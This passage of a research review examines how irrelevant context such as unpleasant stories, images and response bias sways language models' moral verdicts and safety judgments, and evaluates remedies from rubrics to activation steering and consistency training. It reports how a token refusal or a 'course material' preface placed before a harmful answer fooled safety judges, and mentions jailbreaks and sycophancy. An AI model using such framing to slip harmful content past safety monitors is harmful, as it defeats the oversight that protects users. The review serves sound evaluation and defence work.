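Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. For anxiety, k is +1 for a statement such as "I worry about things" and −1 for its opposite, "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Their trait is the midpoint plus half the difference between the answers, which is 4, and their bias is the average answer minus the midpoint, which is 0. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

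Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a personality questionnaire. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, depending on the trait, but only 9 to 16 percent of those between people. Five models answered every statement with the same number. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concludes, more favourably, that models have coherent and fairly stable profiles. But a stable profile could still come from response bias, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response biases are fairly stable too.

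These results concern differences between models, whereas the distractor experiments compare the same model's judgments with and without the story. A constant bias would largely cancel out in that comparison, so bias can explain a shift only if the story changes it. This may have happened with Gemma-3-4B, which called almost everything wrong after unpleasant stories.

Researchers could check whether a model has become harsher or has just started giving higher numbers by asking separately how wrong and how acceptable each act is. Suppose an unpleasant story raises a model's wrongness rating for the bicycle theft from 4 to 5. The model has become harsher if its acceptability rating falls from 2 to 1, but is just giving higher numbers if that rating rises from 2 to 3. Shaw's team controlled for preferences for particular letters by reordering or reassigning the letters, but that doesn't rule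 out a general drift towards answering "wrong".

Small model size doesn't explain such artefacts well. Among the 46 open models that Meyer's team tested, response bias fell only slightly with size, and the decline wasn't significant for any trait. The commercial models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than people. The judgments of some larger models in the distractor experiments also shifted considerably.

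### Which explanation fits best

Measurement problems and confusion probably explain much of the change seen after neutral stories, and most of Llama-3.2-3B's decline in clear-cut dilemmas. They are less convincing explanations for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts depended strongly on whether the story was unpleasant. Learned psychology and leakage would each explain that result, and the existing experiments can't be used to distinguish between them.

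Models learn from what people write, so their shifts may come from people's beliefs about moods or from associations between gloomy words. Either would make the contrast with people less puzzling, because the shifts would not have to match the measured effect of a mood on human verdicts. The model effects may also shrink with further testing, as the human ones did. Shaw's team used only ten unpleasant stories, so another set could give a different average.

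### Pre-training or fine-tuning

If models pick up these tendencies from ordinary text, they should acquire them in pre-training. Evidence on other biases points to both pre-training and fine-tuning. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found stronger biases in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Cheung and colleagues likewise found both of the biases they studied in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version with only pre-training.

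In a later experiment, described in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and, separately, on each other's. They repeated the training with three random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same pre-training had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so pre-training may not fully explain this result. But versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned gave similar results.

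These findings are compatible, because a bias that first appears after fine-tuning can still take its form from pre-training. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgments of logic, T5's score rose from −0.03 before its original fine-tuning to 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32.

Applying this to emotional stories is an extrapolation, because the 32 biases are ones like framing and anchoring. When Shaw and colleagues compared models with and without instruction tuning, tuning seemed to make Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B more sensitive to distractors, but the pattern didn't hold in every model family.

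### Do images make models think fast?

Yang and colleagues interpret their results through dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The psychologist Joshua Greene applied this theory to moral dilemmas, arguing that a quick emotional response makes people refuse to push a man off a footbridge, while slower reasoning leads them to weigh one death against five. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures shift models towards fast, intuitive thinking.

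Greene's theory of human moral judgment is itself uncertain. It predicts that careful thought should make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 studies (14,003 people) that encouraged careful thought or hindered it, for example with a time limit or a string of digits to memorize. The average effect was in the predicted direction but tiny (g = 0.06, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.12), and a trim-and-fill correction reduced it to −0.02. Studies that confirmed their treatment had worked averaged 0.11, so a small effect remains possible.

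Yang's results don't fit the theory well either. Fast thinking should make a judge less sensitive to the number of lives at stake, and several models did become less sensitive when the dilemma was in a picture. It should also make a judge more opposed to using someone's harm as a means, but Llama-3.2-90B and GPT-4o-mini became more willing to do so. Standing to benefit lowered LLaVA's odds of acting by 16 percent in text but raised them by 58 percent in images. In Amit and Greene's experiments, by contrast, vivid mental images seemed to make people reject sacrifice.

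It is also unclear what fast thinking would be in a model. Two possibilities are less computation and a verdict that forms earlier in the network, but pictures don't seem to produce either. A picture adds hundreds of tokens for the model to process in every layer, and in Dehghan Tarzjani's experiment safety verdicts formed at nearly the same layer for words and pictures.

The most useful definition of fast thinking in a model is less written reasoning before an answer, because researchers can measure and change the amount of reasoning. But fast thinking in this sense can't explain Yang's results, because those models had to answer immediately in both text and image modes. If fast thinking is the cause, reasoning should reduce the influence of distractors. When Shaw and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-4B, it made little difference, though they tested only a small subset of distractors.

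Even a close match with human answers wouldn't show that a model has two kinds of thinking. In *A moral Turing test*, two old GPT-3.5 models, like people, accepted a sacrifice more readily when it was impersonal, such as diverting a trolley, than when it required pushing someone. Greene's dual-process account proposes that two kinds of thinking produce this difference in people, but a model could learn the same pattern from text about such dilemmas.

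Yang and colleagues also offer the simpler explanation that developers do most safety training on text. If Gemini-2.5-flash's developers trained it more thoroughly on images, the explanation would help account for why it was more consistent between text and images than most of the other models. Researchers could test the explanation, without relying on any theory of human thought, by giving a model the same safety training with images and seeing whether the gap between text and images closes.

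### What the analogy got right

The human research has still been a good source of experiments. Shaw's prediction about unpleasant stories largely held, and Ong drew on human priming research to design the experiment with kind and selfish pictures. The neutral controls that separated the effect of emotion from the effect of adding any story also came from psychology.

Some of these successful predictions came from human studies whose effects have mostly disappeared in larger samples, so their success doesn't show that people and models share a cause. A stricter test would compare two pleasant feelings, such as amusement and elevation, that moved people's verdicts in opposite directions. If amusing and uplifting stories also moved models' verdicts in opposite directions, pleasant tone alone couldn't explain it, but what the models had learned about human psychology still could.

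## Remedies and what the human parallel says about them

A remedy usually works by acting on a cause. Reminding the student about the fish should make her less harsh because she can stop treating her queasiness as a reaction to the thief. Nobody has shown that an unpleasant story changes a model's verdict in a similar way, so the same reminder might do nothing or might help for a different reason. Only trials on models can show whether it helps, and researchers have now run some.

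### Telling the model to ignore the distraction

If people discount a feeling once they know its source, the obvious remedy for a model is an instruction to ignore irrelevant context. Shaw and colleagues repeated the clear-cut dilemmas with such an instruction in the prompt. The table shows, in percentage points, the mean absolute shift after negative texts and how much lower the probability of the moral choice was after negative texts than after neutral ones.

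| Model | Shift, no instruction | Shift, with instruction | Negative–neutral gap, no instruction | Negative–neutral gap, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 32.1 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The instruction made the shift about two points larger in Gemma and one point larger in Llama, and hardly changed it in the other two models. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the biases are deeply embedded. The last two columns are slightly more encouraging, because the gap between negative and neutral texts, which isolates the effect of emotional content, shrank a little in three of the four models. But these changes are all small, and the shift after neutral texts grew in every model. The instruction is itself added context, and even with no story it lowered Gemma's probability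 of the moral choice from 97.5 to 95.5 percent.

This was a weak test of the human remedy. Schwarz and Clore's interviewer mentioned the weather, whereas this instruction left the model to work out which parts of the prompt were irrelevant. A closer copy would tell the model that the drunk man at the station has nothing to do with the question that follows. The trial also used dilemmas in which the effect on most of the models was only a few points, which left little for a remedy to reduce. Unpleasant stories had much larger effects on Norm Bank, so a remedy could make more difference there.

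### Telling the model what to grade

Changing the instructions worked much better for Zhou and colleagues, who added fixed text to answers and checked whether safety judges changed their verdicts. A token refusal placed before an unchanged harmful answer misled GPT-4o-mini more often than any other addition. With a general grading rubric, it flipped 58 of the judge's 291 correct verdicts, or 19.9 percent. With a stricter rubric, it flipped only 1.7 percent of its correct verdicts.

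Both rubrics stated what to grade and what to ignore, so comparing them can't show which kind of instruction works better. The general rubric defined unsafe content as concrete steps or other usable detail, and asked for a judgment of content rather than tone. It also described the exact trick, specifying that a reply that "begins by refusing but then supplies the operational detail" is unsafe, but the judge still misjudged such replies a fifth of the time. The stricter rubric also listed things to ignore (tone, disclaimers and framing), then asked the judge to "grade only whether specific, convincing, actionable harmful content is present".

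The narrower criterion may explain the improvement, but the rubrics also differed in other ways that may explain it. The stricter rubric was much shorter, and the general one began by asking whether the reply refused, which could have drawn the judge's attention to the token refusal. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare two rubrics of the same length, one that only states the criterion and one that only lists what to ignore.

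The stricter rubric may also have made the judge more likely to mistake genuine refusals for unsafe responses. When the team added a lecture about danger to genuine refusals, the judge wrongly called 2.3 percent of them unsafe under the stricter rubric, compared with 0.4 percent under the general one. The difference is only a handful of verdicts and could be chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the token refusal flipped only 0.4 percent of correct verdicts under the general rubric, so changing the judge helped about as much as changing the rubric.

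Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest going further and asking a judge only whether an answer contains a particular thing, such as misinformation, though they haven't tested this. The mortgage experiment by Chun and Elkins gives the idea some support, because the models had explicit rules to apply and hardly responded to stories of hardship. Moral judgments are harder to narrow down, because whoever replaces "Was it wrong?" with a more definite question, such as "Did he take the bicycle without permission?", has already decided part of the moral issue.

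The human theory of misattribution is about warnings, and the general rubric's results show that a warning can have little effect. The theory doesn't cover how to word a grading criterion, which may have mattered more.

### Thinking for longer

The human evidence gives little reason to expect that deliberation would help much. In the meta-analysis of 68 studies, encouraging or hindering careful thought hardly changed people's judgments about sacrificial dilemmas. But those studies weren't about irrelevant context, so they are only indirect evidence here.

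Shaw and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, using a small random subset of the stories. After negative texts, the mean absolute shift was 5.3 points with reasoning and 5.0 without it. After neutral texts, it was 1.1 points with reasoning and 1.9 without. Reasoning may therefore have reduced the disturbance from adding any story, but not the effect of unpleasant content. That would fit the example in which the model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood, since a model can use reasoning to take a story into account as well as to disregard it.

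van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that reason at length before answering, on the 1,200 posts they had used to compare question formats. These models changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts, from 17.2 percent for o3-mini to 22.9 percent for QwQ-32B. For the ordinary models, the rates between pairs of structured formats were 22 to 28 percent. The reasoning models were mostly different models rather than the same ones with reasoning switched on, so even this small advantage may have another cause.

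Three of the four models show their written reasoning. The team collected 9,831 of these traces and had another model label whether each contained a recheck of the conclusion, such as considering a different reading of the facts. About 46 percent did. A model's verdicts agreed across the three formats 37.9 percent of the time when it rechecked its conclusion in all three, compared with 76.2 percent when it never rechecked.

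When one model rechecked its conclusion about a post, the others did so 85 percent of the time. This suggests that difficult posts cause both the rechecking and the disagreement, so the link between them doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts less stable. But QwQ-32B, which rechecked most often (63 percent of traces), was also the least stable of the four models. Trivial edits flipped 26.9 percent of its verdicts, compared with 13 to 21 percent for the others.

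A long, careful-looking chain of reasoning is poor evidence that a verdict is stable. It may be more useful as a warning that the case is close. When a model rechecks its answer, a developer could have it present both sides instead of a single verdict.

### Asking again, and asking other judges

A developer can run a case through a model several times and take the majority verdict, because the model starts afresh each time, whereas a person usually remembers her first answer. This reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

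The difference shows up clearly in GPT-4o-mini's errors on the token refusal. If each correct verdict had an independent probability p of flipping on every run, the probability that at least two of three runs flip would be

3p² − 2p³

If verdicts flipped independently on each run with probability 0.199, the majority verdict of three runs would flip about 10 percent of the time, and all three would flip less than 1 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that the majority flipped for 18.2 percent of the answers, and all three runs flipped for 14.4 percent. Llama Guard 4's errors were even more persistent. A preface presenting the harmful answer as university course material flipped 12.3 percent of its correct verdicts on a single run and 11.9 percent on all three.

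The team ran the judges at a temperature of zero, where repeated answers should mostly match anyway. A higher temperature wouldn't solve the problem, because the majority over many runs settles on the model's most likely answer, which it already gives at temperature zero. Repetition is still useful for measuring the noise floor and finding cases where the verdict is almost evenly split.

A panel of different models is more likely to work, because their errors may differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared three panels that decided by majority vote. The first used the larger model from each of five families, the second used the smaller models, and the third used three selected judges. They chose Command R Plus because the added material affected it least, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because they agreed well with human raters and had opposite order biases. The order of the answers shifted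 the win rate by 18 points towards the first answer when Llama judged and by 16 points towards the second when Claude judged.

The selected panel was the least affected by irrelevant features, but apologies and the order of the answers still influenced it. Apologies had an effect because they swayed Llama and Claude in the same direction, and two judges can outvote a third. The panel's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the team selected the judges using their results on the same tests.

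Panels should work best when the judges have different weaknesses. The token refusal that flipped 19.9 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts flipped only 0.4 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 0.7 percent of Qwen-Plus's. If these three voted on answers they had all judged correctly before, the majority could flip only when Claude or Qwen did, which would be at most about 1 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues recommend panels but didn't test one.

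Using a panel of models is less promising for emotional stories. All four of Shaw's models judged other people more harshly after unpleasant stories, so a panel of them would have been harsher too. The same limit applies to people because it comes from arithmetic rather than psychology. Voting cancels only the errors that differ between judges, so if a foul smell made all twelve jurors harsher, their vote would be no safer than one juror's judgment.

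### Taking the distraction away

One remedy is to remove the irrelevant context. The simplest way to deal with a bad smell is to open a window, and a court can exclude a gruesome photograph and let a pathologist describe the wounds instead. This remedy ought to transfer to models better than a warning does, because it doesn't require knowing how the context affects judgment.

Shaw and colleagues draw a related lesson from situationism, the view that small features of a situation influence behaviour more than character does. Situationist philosophers recommend managing situations rather than relying on willpower, as when a recovering alcoholic avoids bars. The team suggests caution about using models in settings full of negative emotion, such as mental health counselling. But a client's distress is often part of what the counsellor has to judge, so a developer can't simply remove it.

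A caption is the usual substitute for an image. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tried this substitution on their 57 text pairs, in which the picture stays the same and a one-word change makes the request dangerous.

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 43 | 39 | 28 |
| Caption | 42 | 38 | 24 |
| Neither | 23 | 16 | 10 |

Captions preserved nearly all the pairs that the models had judged correctly. But these pairs are easy to caption, because the words only have to convey the general setting, such as a railing at the edge of a cliff. In the image pairs, the hazard typically filled less than 3 percent of the picture. A model that writes a caption without knowing which detail matters could easily leave out the detergent pod on the saucer. Zou and colleagues object to captions for this reason.

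In the video-game dilemmas of Yang and colleagues, captions kept most models sensitive to the number of lives at stake but only partly preserved other distinctions. When acting meant using someone's harm as a means, Llama-3.2-90B's odds of acting fell by 21 percent with captions and by about a third in text. Standing to benefit lowered LLaVA's odds of acting by only 5 percent with captions and by 16 percent in text.

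The team also estimated how much different features contributed to decisions in trolley problems. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the number of people accounted for about 22 percent with captions and under 5 percent with images. The people's race, gender and profession accounted for 58 percent with captions and 95 percent with images. So captions helped, but when the two groups were the same size, models relied on such personal attributes more with captions than with either short text or images. A caption that describes everyone's appearance may make those details more prominent.

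Captions also don't remove an irrelevant picture's content. A caption of the garbage photograph is a short text about garbage, and Shaw's models responded more to unpleasant texts than to unpleasant pictures. Captioning might therefore make the distraction stronger.

Removing the distraction itself requires someone to decide what is relevant. Shaw and colleagues propose separating fact-gathering from the decision and cutting the prompt down to the core facts, but they haven't tested this. For the bicycle theft, one run of a model would list the facts: a man took a bicycle from his neighbour's yard without asking, and sold it. A second run would judge only that list, without the story or photograph that came before.

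The first run would still read the distraction, and it might omit something important, such as the bicycle lying among the neighbour's rubbish. Rewriting a case can also change the verdict by itself. The two retellings by van Nuenen and Sachdeva flipped about a quarter of verdicts, although new answer labels probably caused some of those changes. A standard list of facts would at least present every case the same way, so a well-written account would have less of an advantage over a clumsy one.

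### Correcting the model from inside

Nobody can reach into a juror's head and subtract the effect of a photograph. With an open model, researchers can attempt roughly that.

Zou and colleagues had found that adding a picture moved two older models' internal states towards "safe". Their correction, called ShiftDC, compares the state for a request with a picture to the state for the same request with a caption. Let x be the state with the picture, m the difference between the two states, and s the direction from unsafe to safe, calculated from text alone. The corrected state is

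x − ((m · s) / (s · s)) s

This correction removes the part of the picture's effect that lies along the safety direction and keeps the rest. Suppose again that a state has only two numbers, and that the first averages 1 for safe requests and 3 for unsafe ones. A harmful request gives (3, 4) with a caption and (1.5, 6) with the picture, so the picture has changed the state by (−1.5, 2). The correction undoes the −1.5, which made the request look safer, and keeps the 2, which may carry useful visual information, so the result is (3, 6). In tests, the method made five models significantly safer without reducing their performance on visual reasoning.

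The method assumes that the caption contains everything relevant to safety. If the caption omits the detergent pod, the picture may correctly shift the model's state towards "unsafe", and the correction would remove that shift. The method works better when the picture illustrates an obviously harmful request than when the hazard is a small detail.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, in which a model represents a hazard but the information doesn't reach its verdict. They calculated how far each visual token would push the text after the picture towards "unsafe". They then multiplied the attention weights from that text to the top 10 percent of visual tokens by 32, in the layers before the final token takes over. They chose the settings on half the image pairs and tested them on the other half.

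The change recovered 32 of 59 hazards that the models had seen but missed, and raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180. The best of several alternatives, which included pushing the state towards "unsafe" and boosting attention to the whole picture, recovered 18 hazards. The same boost in later layers recovered only one, which supports the team's account of where the information gets lost. Without further adjustment, the method also raised the number of correct pairs on the situational-safety benchmark, out of 600, from 107 to 137 in one model, from 72 to 187 in another and from 191 to 290 in the third.

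The models still misjudged almost half of the original pairs, and more than half on the benchmark. The team also didn't test unrelated pictures, and a method that amplifies whatever looks most dangerous could make a gruesome but irrelevant photograph more influential.

Human research didn't suggest either method. Both teams began by measuring how a particular set of models represents safety.

### Training for consistency

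Some philosophers answer situationism by arguing that virtue is a skill, and that few people have practised it enough to withstand a bad situation. This suggests training as a remedy, and consistency training is a close counterpart for models. A researcher records a model's answer to a plain question, adds an irrelevant cue to the question, and trains the model to give its original answer. This pushes J(x, c) in the invariance test towards the model's verdict on x alone. Nobody has to write correct answers, because the model's original answers serve as the training targets.

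Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist one kind of biasing cue. Biased reasoning fell by 86 percent on new tasks with the same kind of cue, and by an average of 37 percent with kinds that hadn't appeared in training. The smaller effect on unfamiliar cues matters for moral distractors, since no training set could include every story, smell or photograph that might precede a moral question.

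In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared training the model to match its original answers with training it to match its original activations. Both methods made the model less likely to adopt a user's beliefs, and matching answers worked better against text meant to trick it into fulfilling harmful requests. Neither study used emotional stories or moral verdicts, but the method would be easy to apply to them.

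Consistency training preserves the model's original answers, including its mistakes. It can also teach the model to ignore context that it should use.

### Why steadiness alone is a bad target

A hypothetical test has 100 pairs, each with an image and a question. In 50, the question is harmless and the image is unrelated, like a photograph of a bus beside a question about the French Revolution. In the other 50, a hazard is visible only in the image, like a red traffic light beside the question "Can I cross now?" The table shows how three invented judges might do on this test.

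| Judge | Harmless questions judged safe (of 50) | Hazards caught (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores every image | 50 | 0 |
| Calls everything with an image unsafe | 0 | 50 |
| Uses images, with some errors | 45 | 40 |

The judge that ignores images is perfectly steady on the first 50 pairs but misses every hazard in the second 50. The judge that uses images is misled by irrelevant pictures five times, so it looks worse on steadiness alone, but it is right 85 times out of 100, compared with 50 for each of the others.

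Consistency training on only the first 50 pairs would favour the wrong judge, because the one that ignores images scores best on them. The model could improve its score by learning which images are irrelevant or by learning to ignore all images, and the second may be easier. The training set therefore also needs cases in which the verdict should change. For the bicycle theft, it would include both the ordinary photograph of garbage and the one with the bicycle lying among the bags.

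Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model judges the safe image safe and the unsafe image unsafe. A model that ignores the images or calls everything unsafe gives both the same verdict and scores zero. Greater caution alone therefore can't explain the rise from 66 to 93 correct pairs.

The other remedies need the same check. An instruction to ignore irrelevant context could make a model ignore relevant context too, and a list of core facts could leave out the decisive one. Shaw's trial of the instruction had no cases where the added story should have changed the answer, so it couldn't have detected whether the model was ignoring relevant context.

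### What to borrow from research on people

Findings about people are a sound basis for deciding what to test. For example, they suggest comparing a specific reminder with a general warning, which would be informative even if neither helped. If models have learned from text that people can set a mood aside once they notice it, then naming the unpleasant story should weaken its effect. If the story's gloomy tone simply carries over into the answer, naming the story should make little difference, and might even strengthen the effect by mentioning it again.

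A remedy that works for people would carry over to a model only if it acted on a cause that people and models share, and nobody has established such a cause for irrelevant context. The evidence that naming a feeling's source helps people is itself weak, so it gives little reason to expect the same remedy to help models.

Developers can't conclude from a null result in people that unpleasant context won't affect a model, either. The large bitter-drink replication found almost no effect on moral judgment, but GPT-4.1 became much harsher on Norm Bank after unpleasant stories. The replication tested the effect of a bitter taste, while the model was given a paragraph of text about a drunk man.

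Researchers also have less need to infer a model's behavior from studies of people, because they can test the model directly and cheaply. Landy and Goodwin estimated that detecting the likely effect of disgust in people would take about 2,600 participants. Zhou and colleagues' experiment, with eight judges and 600 answers, cost less than $10 in model usage.
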